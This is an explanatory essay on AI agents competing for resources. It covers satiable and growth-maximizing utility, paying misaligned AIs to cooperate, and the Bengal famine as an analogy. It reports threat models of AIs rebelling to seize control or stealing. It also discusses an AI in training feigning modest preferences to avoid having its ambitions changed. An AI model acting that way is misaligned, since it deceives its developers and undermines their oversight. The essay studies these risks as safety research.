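# Resource competition between satiable and growth-maximizing AI agents

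## Satiable agents, growth-maximizing agents and rival resources

AI agents compete for resources when several AI systems, or AI systems and people, draw on supplies that cannot serve all of them at once. Writers on AI safety have mostly worried about systems that can always use more energy, matter or computing power. Other systems might want only a limited amount, much as a person stops wanting food after a meal. Wanting little may protect these systems, and people, from the expanding ones, depending on how far they all need the same resources and on the rule for dividing them.

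### Curves that flatten and curves that keep rising

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. For questions about resources, the forum essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses a narrower version, which scores each amount of resources by how good an outcome the agent could reach with it. On this definition, an agent doesn't have to value resources for their own sake. A program whose only goal is winning at chess still gets utility from electricity, to the extent that electricity helps it win.

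A satiable agent is one that gains little or nothing toward its goals from resources beyond some amount. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research group Forethought for training AIs to have such preferences, uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how soon the curve flattens. Utility stays below 1 however large w becomes. With w in dollars and α at 0.01, the first $100 raises utility from 0 to 0.63, and the next $100 adds 0.23. Going from $1,000 to $1 million adds less than 0.0001.

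Forethought calculates that an agent with that curve would take a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe, a choice most people would find strange. If an agent's utility instead rises in a straight line, each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the one before. This second agent would give up the same 50% chance only for a guaranteed payment of more than half the universe. It is a growth-maximizing agent, meaning it can always use more resources for its goals and so keeps acquiring them.

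An agent can have diminishing returns to wealth and still be a growth-maximizer. If its utility is the logarithm of wealth, going from $1 million to $2 million is worth exactly as much as going from $1 to $2, so the agent always has reason to double its holdings. A satiable agent, meanwhile, may need a lot of wealth before it is nearly satisfied. With α at 0.01 it reaches 99% of its maximum utility at about $460, but with α at 0.000001, another value Forethought considers, it needs about $4.6 million.

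Diminishing returns may be common because, as *All About Concave and Convex Agents* points out, an agent does the most valuable thing first, and the best projects run out. The essay also considers agents whose curves get steeper, so that they want more the more they have. It suggests that reinforcement learning (training by reward) might produce some of these agents, since developers may have to exaggerate small late gains to keep a system improving. One commenter replied that such agents would repeatedly stake everything on long odds and nearly always end up with nothing. The essay's author was not fully persuaded. If the commenter is right, the growth-maximizers that last long enough to compete have straight or gently bending curves.

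### Why more resources serve almost any goal

The expectation that many AIs would seek resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and explained that having more of them helps with almost all goals. His usual example is a robot built to win chess games. More computing power improves its play, and money buys books and tutors, so its harmless-looking goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that speed matters because whoever gets a resource first has longer to use it and can keep others away from it. The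 same motive also encourages agents to use resources efficiently and to invent, including new ways to use solar and fusion energy, which would enlarge the supply for everyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an AI could have reason to keep acquiring resources even if it had no interest in social status, which often drives people to accumulate far more than they need. He called the supposition that such an AI would stop early "entirely unwarranted". He reasoned that, with mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thinking, backup copies and defences. Getting more would also become easier. A single self-reproducing space probe could in principle start the settlement of a large part of the universe, so even an agent that cared only about its home planet might find it worthwhile to gather resources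 elsewhere and use them to guard that planet.

Bostrom's hardest case for any neat division of agents is a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to verify that check. Each test is worth less than the last, but the machine keeps going if acquiring resources has no downside and no other action promises more. Diminishing returns restrain an agent only when acquiring resources has a downside, which leaves open whether an AI could be satiable as a whole. Bostrom also gives exceptions in the other direction. An agent may not try to expand if it has no easy way to do so, and a latecomer may find that rivals already hold everything within reach.

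Part of the argument follows from logic alone, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states it as an inequality. If an agent gains new plans and keeps all its old ones, at their old value and with no new drawbacks, the best result it can attain is at least as good as before. A fully satiated agent would do no better than before, which the inequality allows. In practice, acquiring resources also takes time and provokes responses from others, and either can outweigh the benefit.

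Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a more detailed model. Its universe consists of separate regions, and the agent assigns each unit of its resources to at most one region. The agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its utility, even if people live there. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that borrows some resources, uses none of them up permanently and yields new ones, as a solar panel can generate more energy than it took to make. They proved that the agent can carry out a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to, using resources its other plans leave idle, without losing any utility. The agent's indifference therefore does not protect the region, and if the new resources have any use elsewhere, the agent has a reason to act there. They argue that the agent would trade with others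 only as long as trade benefited it more than force.

The model's weakness is that it has only one decision-maker. It represents everyone else only as a feature of some region, so it includes resistance and retaliation only if the modeller adds them. The result supports the claim that growth-maximizers have a motive to take resources that others use. How often they would succeed, or find the attempt worthwhile, depends on circumstances that the model doesn't specify.

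Satiable AIs need fewer resources than growth-maximizing ones, but they still need some. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "resource constraint thesis" for the claim that an AI agent, whatever its goal, needs money, energy and above all compute (the processing capacity of computer chips), because it cannot run without compute. Satiable and growth-maximizing AIs therefore participate in at least some of the same markets.

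### Rivalry and excludability

Satiable and growth-maximizing agents compete only over rival resources. A resource is rival when one party's use of a unit makes that unit unavailable to others at the same time. Electricity is rival because a kilowatt-hour that runs a server cannot also heat a kettle, whereas any number of people can use a published mathematical proof at once.

Excludability is a separate property. A resource is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Electricity is excludable as well as rival, since a power company can disconnect a customer who does not pay. The published proof is neither. A fishery on the open sea is rival, because a fish caught by one boat is lost to every other boat, but it is not excludable in practice, because nobody can easily stop other boats from coming. A proof that a company keeps secret is excludable but not rival, because the company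 can withhold it from others but does not deplete it by using it.

The conflict arises because the resource is rival, and the ways of settling it depend on whether the resource is excludable. For example, a village might take ten tonnes of fish a year and want no more. If a growing fleet works the same water, the fleet gets the fish that the village leaves behind, and taking less gives the village no claim on next year's catch. Electricity is excludable, so the village could hold a contract for its supply if it could pay.

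The words "at the same time" matter because some uses tie up a resource for much longer than others. A server that is busy tonight may be free tomorrow, whereas copper inside a transformer stays there for decades. A pool is a stock or flow from which several parties draw, such as the capacity of one power grid. Resource overlap is the extent to which two parties' needs draw on the same pools.

### Putting a number on overlap

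Ecologists have a measure for this. Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed it in 1967 for species that share food or living space, and the textbook chapter *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* (2021) sets it out. The effect of party j on party i is

α(j on i) = Σ pᵢpⱼ / Σ pᵢ²

where p is the share of a party's total use that goes to a given resource, and the sums run over all resources. The top of the fraction is large when both parties concentrate on the same things. The bottom compares i with itself, so the result says how hard one unit of j's use presses on i, next to one more unit of use by i's own kind.

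The chapter gives a worked example of two seed-eating finches in Kenya. The green-winged pytilia took 78% of its seeds from one genus of grass, and the vitelline masked weaver took 59% of its seeds from a plant the pytilia did not eat at all. The calculated effect of the weaver on the pytilia is 0.22, and that of the pytilia on the weaver is 0.36.

A satiable agent might use equal amounts of compute and power, while an expansionist might spread its use evenly over compute, power, land and materials.

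| Resource | Satiable agent's share | Expansionist's share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Power | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Land | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Materials | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The satiable agent's squared shares add up to 0.5 and the expansionist's to 0.25. The expansionist's effect on the satiable agent is therefore 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 per unit, and the reverse effect is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The satiable agent has twice the effect per unit because its whole unit goes to compute and power, which both agents use, while half of each expansionist unit goes to land and materials, which the satiable agent doesn't use. Most people would guess the opposite, since the expansionist uses everything the satiable agent uses. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* also describes the specialist as the party that faces total overlap, but its formula and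 its finch example show the specialist having the larger effect.

These effects are per unit, and the two agents differ greatly in size. If the expansionist uses 1,000 units and the satiable agent uses one, the satiable agent exerts a pressure of 1 on the expansionist. The expansionist exerts a pressure of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 on the satiable agent, the same as 500 more agents like the satiable one would.

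Even 500 means little without knowing how much use the shared pools can support. MacArthur and Levins designed their measure to imitate the coefficients in the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of competing populations. In that model, a population stops growing when its own numbers plus the weighted numbers of its competitor reach the most that the environment can support. A combined load of 501 would leave ample room if the pools could support 10,000 units of the satiable agent's kind of use, but none if they could support only 400.

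The same chapter reports that ecologists have largely stopped inferring competition from overlap. Two species may share a food that is not scarce, and two species with no measured overlap may still compete. Shares of use also give heavy weight to abundant resources, even those that renew too quickly to run short. The result also depends on how resources are categorized. If the two agents in the example use separate power grids, counted as separate resources, the expansionist's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither agent's consumption changes. Shares of use alone therefore cannot show whether needing little protects an agent.

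### Four questions for each case

What the measure leaves out suggests what to ask wherever an expanding party and a modest one might collide.

1. Is the pool the same? Two parties may both use electricity and never affect each other, if they live on unconnected grids.
2. How large is the fixed requirement beside the pool? The fixed requirement is the amount an agent must have, whatever its price.
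3. How fast does supply respond? If a higher price soon brings new production, an expanding buyer may leave everyone else about where they were. If new supply takes ten years, the others have to get through the ten years.
4. What rule allocates the resource: price, ownership, law or force?

A satiable agent that needs very little can still fail to get it. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 units and a satiable agent must have one. A growth-maximizing agent could spare that unit by giving up only 0.1% of the pool, but the small size of the sacrifice gives it no reason to do so. If the units are allocated by price, the satiable agent faces another problem. In many markets, all buyers pay the marginal price, which is the price at which the last unit sells. The larger buyer's demand raises that price for everyone, and above some level the satiable agent cannot afford even one unit.

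An agent that already owns the one unit it needs can refuse every offer, or sell and collect a scarcity rent, the income that owners of a limited resource earn because others bid for it. Expansion by other agents may therefore enrich a small owner, even if it ruins a small buyer with the same needs. Law can reserve a share for someone regardless of bids, as long as the law holds. Under force, the modest party keeps only what it can defend or what the stronger party does not bother to take. These rules depend on one another, because prices and titles matter only where something deters theft. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft and murder as ways for a resource-seeking system to get what others have, and a goal such as winning at chess does not itself include a preference for trade.

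In the market cases, companies that build and run data centers stand in for growth-maximizing agents. Their purchases can show what happens to households, farms and smaller firms when a rich buyer enters a market quickly, how long new supply takes to arrive, and who pays in the meantime. They are not evidence of what AI systems want. A data center company expands because managers and investors expect customers to pay, and it stops when they no longer do. Much of what it buys ends up serving people. It also mostly obeys the law and buys what it needs, so its record is evidence about how price, ownership and regulation allocate resources, but it gives almost no guidance on what a growth-maximizing agent would do if it could get resources more easily by force than by trade.

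## What people and satiable AIs need

A person's needs are easier to measure than an AI's. Human bodies are much alike, and researchers have worked out how much energy, material and land it takes to feed, house and educate one person. For AIs, the most useful figures come from proposals to build or pay systems that would be content with little.

### The decent living basket

The studies of people start from decent living standards, an inventory of goods and services that the energy researchers Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min drew up in 2018. To qualify, an item must meet at least one basic need without stopping other people from meeting theirs. It must also be either the only way to meet that need or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

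*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) puts quantities on the inventory. Each person gets 15 square metres of floor space, 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of water a day, and 4 kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, with the travel depending on how densely people live. A household of four shares a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. The inventory also includes schools and hospitals.

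The researchers multiplied each quantity by the energy needed to supply it, including the energy used to make things such as buildings and vehicles. New clothes take about 100 megajoules per kilogram, so 4 kilograms add 0.4 gigajoules (GJ) a year. The total was 15.3 GJ per person per year, with national figures between 13 and 18.4 GJ. Using 15 GJ a year is equivalent to drawing about 475 watts continuously, roughly as much as a small heater. Food and travel each account for about a fifth of the total. Phone networks and data centers use about 13 watts per person, so even this frugal life depends on some of the same infrastructure as AI.

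The 15.3 GJ figure describes what is technically possible, assuming the most efficient technology everywhere, including new housing for the entire world. With less advanced technology and somewhat more generous consumption, the same model gives about 40 GJ. Adding up a list of needs also tends to give low estimates, because it's easier to forget an item than to count one twice. *Providing decent living standards for all is possible* (Vélez, 2025) puts the range of earlier estimates at 9 to 36 GJ, or roughly 285 to 1,140 watts.

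*How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024) estimates that everyone in a projected population of 8.5 billion could have the basket for 30% to 44% of the energy the world now uses. The lower figure assumes 14.7 GJ per person with the most efficient technology, and the higher one assumes 21.5 GJ with good technology already in wide use. The paper also estimates that more than 80% of people lack at least one part of the basket today.

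Those two findings are compatible because a pool of resources can far exceed everyone's fixed requirements and still leave many people without theirs. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed*, calculated how much energy a country must use per person for its poorest tenth to reach the minimum, if inequality stays as it is. With current technology, the minimum averages 22 GJ worldwide, but the required national average is 43 GJ. India's minimum is 20.5 GJ, so it would need an average of about 38 GJ, but it uses 17. World consumption averages 55 GJ, yet half of all countries fall short.

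People need materials and land as well as energy. The same study puts the minimum for materials at 4.6 tonnes per person per year, compared with current use of 12 tonnes. For land, Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, estimate that 7.3 billion people would need 20 to 22 million square kilometres, or 2,700 to 3,000 square metres each. That is about 200 times the floor space in the basket. Most of this land is used to grow food, so a data center that takes farmland competes with people even if it displaces no homes.

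### What people want beyond it

Most people would object to living on this basket. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2025) compares it with the minimum that British focus groups thought anyone should have to live on. Rao and Min's standards, as McElroy and O'Neill applied them, include nine years of schooling but no holidays, toys, meals out, furniture or paid care. The focus groups wanted larger homes for couples and families, some money for recreation and a basic set of furniture. McElroy and O'Neill added university education and most of the costs of government. This "good life" requires 73 GJ of energy and 13.2 tonnes of materials per person a year.

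| Level of energy use | GJ per person per year | Steady watts |
|---|---|---|
| Decent living, most efficient technology | 15.3 | 485 |
| Decent living, current technology | 22 | 700 |
| Average needed for the poorest tenth to reach that level | 43 | 1,360 |
| Current world average | 55 | 1,740 |
| Minimum by the standards of British focus groups | 73 | 2,310 |
| National averages in the United States and Canada | over 200 | over 6,300 |

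The rows aren't strictly comparable. McElroy and O'Neill assumed Britain's existing supply chains and technology, which explains part of the gap between 15 GJ and 73 GJ. Even so, the living standard that people in a rich country consider a minimum takes more energy than the average person in the world uses.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two views on whether human wants have a limit. Effective accelerationists, who favour the fastest possible technological growth, hold that human needs and wants are infinite. Post-growth economists, including O'Neill and his colleagues, reply that once people have met their needs, extra income does little for their wellbeing. Research reviewed by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues gives the second view some support. Across countries, measures such as life expectancy improve with energy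 use, but the gains level off above 100 to 150 GJ of primary energy per person, a figure that includes losses in power stations and refineries.

However, consumption doesn't level off at the same point, partly because people want status. If every house on a street gains a floor, none stands out more than before, so anyone who wants to stand out has a reason to add another. Other wants, such as curing diseases or giving children better chances, may have no obvious end either. People are therefore satiable in food and warmth but much less so in space, comfort and position. Their fixed requirement is a few hundred watts, and most of what they bid for is beyond that.

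### The price of an AI's cooperation

A misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) might try to seize control because otherwise it gets nothing it wants. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, the source of the flattening utility curve in the previous section, is meant to reduce this risk. If a little money would nearly satisfy the AI, its developers can afford to pay it that much, and it would then risk losing the money by trying to seize control.

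Suppose the coefficient α in that curve is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring practically unlimited wealth and a utility of almost 1, and failure would bring a utility of 0, so rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the AI also thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393, which Forethought rounds up to $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth the same.

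The offer needed depends heavily on how much the AI trusts that it will be paid. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, the same formula would give an offer of $81. At 50.1% it would give $622. At 50% or below, no offer would work, because even unlimited pay would at best be as good for the AI as rebelling. For the same reason, an outside bidder cannot win the AI over by offering more if the AI sees no more than a 50% chance that the bidder will keep its promise.

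Other AIs might be much harder to satisfy. With a coefficient 10,000 times smaller, the curve flattens 10,000 times more slowly and the offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could still be a good bargain for very capable labour.

An AI that needs too little can also cause trouble. Suppose an AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the coefficient at 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50. With the coefficient at 0.1, the AI is more easily satisfied, and $10 already provides most of the utility it can ever gain. Stealing then has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals.

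Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, it recommends granting such wants when an AI already has them, as long as the AI isn't caught undermining its developers' control. The main example is an AI that has come to care about its reward, the score it receives in training. Developers could promise it the top score after every task and compute the corresponding training update, without ever deploying the updated model. This would take a little computing power and almost none of the other resources that people use.

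The essay compares this want to hunger. Good people get hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to give people honest ways to get food. To find the right reward, developers would look for one that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. Some wants don't fit this scheme because they would be expensive or dangerous to grant. For example, an AI might insist on influencing the model that does a company's most important work, or care about distant events that developers cannot control.

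### Wages, running costs and a billion copies

The AI's wage of ten cents a day pays for its cooperation, not for the chips and electricity it runs on. Forethought calculates that, for an AI producing 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, this wage comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens. That is roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charged customers for their best models in 2026. At those prices, running the AI costs about $100 a day, so its daily wage would buy about a minute and a half of running time, and the full $394 would buy four days.

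List prices include the developer's profit, so the true cost is lower. Even at a tenth of the price, running the AI would cost 100 times its wage. A company that runs the AI for its own purposes pays these costs. But an AI that had to rent its own chips could be almost fully satisfied with its wealth and still unable to afford another week of operation. This would be a problem unless the AI could achieve its goal without continuing to run. For example, an AI that wanted $394 worth of paperclips could order them and accept being switched off.

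How much compute a satiable AI uses also depends on the company's goals. If the AI works for an expanding business, it will use as much compute as the business finds profitable, even if it would settle for less. O'Neill and colleagues go further and argue that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth. They recommend satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the greatest possible one, for both the economy and AI.

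Small needs also add up when a model has many instances. Forethought distinguishes between a model's weights (the stored numbers that define it) and its instances (the separate copies running at any moment). If instances care only about their own pay, each one needs a wage. Paying a billion instances 10 cents a day would cost $36.5 billion a year. If they care about one another's pay as much as their own, paying one is enough, at $36.50 a year. Forethought recommends paying every instance, because nobody knows in advance which case will apply.

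AIs that are harder to satisfy soon become impossible to satisfy in large numbers. At $1,000 a day each, satisfying a billion instances would take $365 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces. Running costs also grow with the number of instances. At $100 a day each, running a billion would cost $36.5 trillion a year, though prices would surely change long before anyone ran that many.

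One agent that needs a watt of power uses a negligible amount, but a billion of them need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each needed the 475 watts that a decent human life requires, they would need 475 gigawatts. The human population changes slowly enough for planners to build supply ahead of demand, whereas a developer can copy a model as quickly as it can find chips to run it on. Satiable agents therefore leave enough of a shared resource for others only if something also limits how many agents there are.

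### Whether one unsatisfied want is enough

Everything so far assumes that an AI can be satiable as a whole. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, answers "Probably not." A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land hoards oxygen. The same diver may also want to improve the world, and there may always be more ways to do that. An agent with both kinds of want has no limit on what it wants overall.

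According to the argument, an AI could end up seeking resources endlessly in several ways. It might have many goals that a single nuclear power plant could satisfy and one that more resources would always help. It might never be certain that it has succeeded, like Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, and keep using more resources to become surer. Or it might want to protect something forever, and build defences against aliens who could arrive in millions of years. The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will always call for more resources.

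This is correct as a claim about preferences, because if one part of an agent's utility always rises with resources and no other part falls, the total always rises too. Forethought's own AIs fit this description, since their utility keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it, and Forethought accepts that they would still prefer more to less. But what an agent would do to get more depends on whether its utility has a ceiling.

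Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.99 to goals that one power plant can satisfy, and 0.01 to a goal that would take the rest of the universe. Each goal's contribution is capped at its weight, so the AI can score at most 1. If it keeps its power plant and takes nothing more, it scores 0.99. If it tries to take everything, it scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 99%. Although the AI has a use for the whole universe, it behaves like a satisfied agent whenever taking more carries a real risk. In a market, it would offer very little for extra resources and end up mainly with what other buyers didn't want.

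The same reasoning applies to endless checking. If the AI is already 99.9999% sure that its task is done, all further checking is worth at most one millionth of the task's value, and a tiny risk or drawback outweighs that. Distant threats matter little if the AI also discounts the future. At 1% a year, a loss a thousand years away counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of the same loss today, and a loss a million years away for practically nothing.

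This reply works only if the remaining goal has a ceiling. If that goal gains a full point for every star the AI controls, its weight of 0.01 hardly matters, because enough stars will outweigh everything else. A ceiling can also be very high. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI might be satisfiable and still need a whole galaxy.

Even with a low ceiling, the reply fails when taking more carries almost no risk. An AI that was 99.9% sure of winning would make the attempt in the example above to gain its last 1%. Forethought concedes that payment won't hold back AIs that are more confident of a successful rebellion than of being paid, and Redwood Research expects satiation to stop working once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. The three therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, while the other two mainly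 hope to get honest work from the weaker systems that come before it. A weaker AI could still overestimate its chances and rebel, as Redwood Research also warns.

Discounting removes an AI's motive to prepare for remote aliens, but a threat next year still counts almost in full, and *If Anyone Builds It* notes that people could build a rival superintelligence. A steady wage is also worth less to an impatient AI. At a discount rate of 50% a year instead of 10%, a wage of 10 cents a day is worth about $79 today, so the developers would have to pay five times as much to offer the same value.

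An AI with mixed motives is a harder case still. Redwood Research imagines one in which 90% of the motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and dangerous. Once developers have met the modest wants, the AI puts nearly all of its remaining effort into the ambitious ones. It still has a reason to hold back, because it would lose what it has if someone caught it, but meeting its modest wants could make it more focused on taking control.

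A satiable AI might also reason itself into taking risks that its preferences would normally rule out. Many cautious agents would refuse a single gamble but accept a hundred of them, since the wins and losses tend to average out. Many copies of an AI could use that reasoning to agree to take a risk together. Forethought chose its curve partly because an agent with that curve who dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes the whole set. Such an agent also stays equally cautious as it gets richer. However, it will hardly ever make risky investments, so its share of any pool is likely to shrink if other users expand.

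### Tests on language models

Forethought reports early experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to be cautious in low-stakes choices and then gave them choices with astronomically high stakes. Across several training methods, much of the caution carried over, but not all. This is encouraging for the proposal, because nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world. The results don't show that a model would stop acquiring resources once it had enough. A model that prefers a safe $40 to a coin flip for $100 dislikes risk, but it could still accept every safe dollar on offer.

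Redwood Research describes a much smaller trial with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. In each of two conversations, the model received a draft of the proposal and a history question. It could choose either a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly took the donation in one conversation and rejected both options in the other. It said it didn't think it had hidden wants of the kind the draft described. Two conversations are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the draft may have suggested to the model that such wants were unwelcome.

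Effort could be a more revealing measure. A satisfied AI might give up sooner, such as after its code has failed the same test ten times. Redwood Research considers this a plausible drawback of satiation and suggests that a little extra training could remove it. That training might also remove the satisfaction, so that the AI works hard because small payments no longer satisfy it, much as people get used to a higher income and begin to want more. Forethought expects less conflict between satiation and effort. A flattening utility curve describes choices between gambles, and Forethought thinks developers could train an AI to work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth.

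An AI that understands it is in training could defeat any test of this kind. If it had large ambitions, it would have a reason to choose the modest option every time, so that developers would deploy it without changing those ambitions.

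## Rice in Bengal in 1943: how a small need can be priced out

People need only a limited amount of food. In Bengal, a province of British India, a normal year's rice came to about a pound a day per adult. Yet the famine of 1943 and 1944 killed 1.5 million people by the official count, and the economist Amartya Sen put the toll at about three million in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He argued that Bengal had more rice in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, and that people starved mainly because others could pay more for it.

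Sen's entitlement approach begins with what each person can legally obtain. A person has an endowment, such as land, stored food or the ability to work, and can turn it into other goods through trade, production or state benefits. People starve when they can't get enough food this way. That can happen because they lose part of their endowment or because it buys less than before. If a month's wages buy 100 pounds of rice and the price of rice then quadruples, the same wages buy 25 pounds, even if the harvest was normal.

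### Why the price rose

Bengal harvested nearly three-quarters of its rice in November and December. A cyclone struck in October 1942, heavy rain and a fungus followed, and the winter crop was 17% below the average of the previous four years. Japan's conquest of Burma had also ended rice imports from there. Sen added together the winter crop, the smaller harvests of 1943 and net imports. The total was about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above that of 1941. After he included wheat and allowed for population growth, grain per person was still about 9% higher than in 1941.

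The price moved far more than the supply. A maund is about 82 pounds.

| Date | Wholesale price in Calcutta (rupees per maund) |
|---|---|
| December 1941 | about 7 |
| September 1942 | about 10 |
| December 1942 | 13 to 14 |
| March 1943 | 21 |
| May 1943 | 30 to 31 |
| August 1943 | 37 |

The government then set a maximum price, so official quotations stopped, but in October rice was reportedly selling for 80 rupees in Chittagong and 105 in Dacca.

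Sen attributes the first part of the price rise to the war. The authorities were building on an unprecedented scale and paid for much of the work with newly printed money. Soldiers, builders and workers in war industries had more to spend, and they bid for the same rice as everyone else. Their spending drove up the price of a scarce resource, as machines' bidding does in some economic models, although these buyers were not growth-maximizing agents.

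After the poor winter harvest, farmers and traders also held rice back. The price had more than doubled in a year and traders could borrow at about 7%, so storing rice was very profitable. Other provinces had banned exports, so higher prices in Bengal could not draw in more rice from them. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) reports in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* that in early June 1943 a maund cost 30.5 rupees in one Bengal market and 6.25 in Sind, on the other side of India. Most buyers in Bengal were therefore competing for Bengal's own rice.

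### Who starved and who didn't

Farm records from the district of Birbhum show that the price of rice rose more than fivefold between December 1941 and May 1943, while the daily wage for unskilled men rose by 35%. A day's wage bought about a quarter as much rice as before. By that summer, what a barber earned from a haircut bought less than a fifth as much. The authorities also made things harder for fishermen by removing larger boats from much of the province to keep them from a possible Japanese invasion force. As rural people became poorer, they stopped buying fish, milk and other things they could do without, which ruined some of the sellers.

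Sen compared occupations using a survey of 386 villages conducted after the famine. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of agricultural labourers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3% of families who farmed their own land or worked a landlord's land for a share of the crop. A survey of five villages in Faridpur, a badly affected district, found destitution rates of 52% for labourers and 18% for peasants and sharecroppers.

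The sharecroppers are the most informative group. In normal times they were often no better off than labourers, but labourers were mostly paid in money, while sharecroppers received their share of the harvest in rice, which they could eat whatever its market price.

Calcutta's workers were also protected, but through official and employers' schemes that guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants, because the government wanted to keep the city's war industries running. Other residents could buy subsidized rice in designated shops. People in the city saw the famine mainly through the starving people who arrived from the countryside, and relief organizations had to dispose of 3,363 bodies there in October 1943 alone. In March 1943 the government went back to buying rice for the city in the rural districts at market prices. Prices there rose sharply, so supplying the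 city's rations helped make rice more expensive for people who had no ration.

### The affordability condition

A short inequality captures the difference between the labourer and the sharecropper. Suppose an agent needs n units of a resource, owns e units and has an amount of money m left after its other essential expenses. At a price p, its money and its units are together worth m + pe, and the amount it needs is worth pn. It can therefore meet its need only if

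m + pe ≥ pn

Subtracting pe from both sides gives m ≥ p(n − e), so the agent's money must cover the cost of the units it lacks. If e is less than n, the agent has a cutoff price of m / (n − e), above which it must go without part of what it needs. If e is at least n, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so no price can exclude the agent.

For example, take someone who needs 2 maunds of rice, enough for about five months at a pound a day, and has 30 rupees.

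| Maunds owned | Cutoff price (rupees) | When the market price passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | By March 1943 |
| 0.5 | 20 | By March 1943 |
| 1 | 30 | By May 1943 |
| 1.5 | 60 | Only in the worst-hit markets, by October 1943 |
| 2 | None | Never |

The first half-maund raises the cutoff by 5 rupees, the second by 10 and the third by 30. The fourth removes the cutoff altogether.

The size of the need does not matter on its own. If n, e and m all shrink to a thousandth of their size, the cutoff price stays the same, so an agent that needs very little and has correspondingly little money is as exposed as a large one. Needing little helps because it makes full ownership cheap. In December 1942, at about 13.5 rupees a maund, the person in the example could have spent 27 of their 30 rupees on both maunds and been secure for five months. By March, 30 rupees bought less than a maund and a half.

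A store of rice runs out, so an agent with a continuing need has to own something that keeps producing, as a peasant's land does. A satiable AI might need to own chips and a power source. If it rents them, it can be priced out, like a labourer who has to buy rice. A ration can replace ownership if it covers the whole need at a price the agent can pay, but only for as long as someone supplies it.

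Agents can also lose what they own before the price reaches its peak. According to Sen, many peasants sold more than their surplus when prices rose after the harvest, then had to buy rice back later at a much higher price. A peasant with 2 maunds of rice and no money who sold one maund for 21 rupees in March had a cutoff price of 21 rupees from then on. By May the price was above 30. Peasants lost land too. Ó Gráda reports 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and nearly 23% of families had to sell or mortgage some or all of their rice land.

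Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, found that the famine tended to be worse in districts where more peasants had sold their land rights in the 1930s, often because of debt. The data are rough and show only an association, but it is the one we would expect from the condition.

Ownership protects an agent only if someone enforces it. Sen notes that people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was guarding. The law that kept them out also protected the peasant's rice from hungry neighbours, but only partly: one official reported in March 1943 that looting had become frequent. The law did not protect owners from the state, which removed about 40,000 tons of rice from coastal districts to keep it from the Japanese and forcibly requisitioned more from mills and warehouses around Calcutta. In the condition, e should therefore include only the units that an agent can keep.

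### Whether there was a shortage after all

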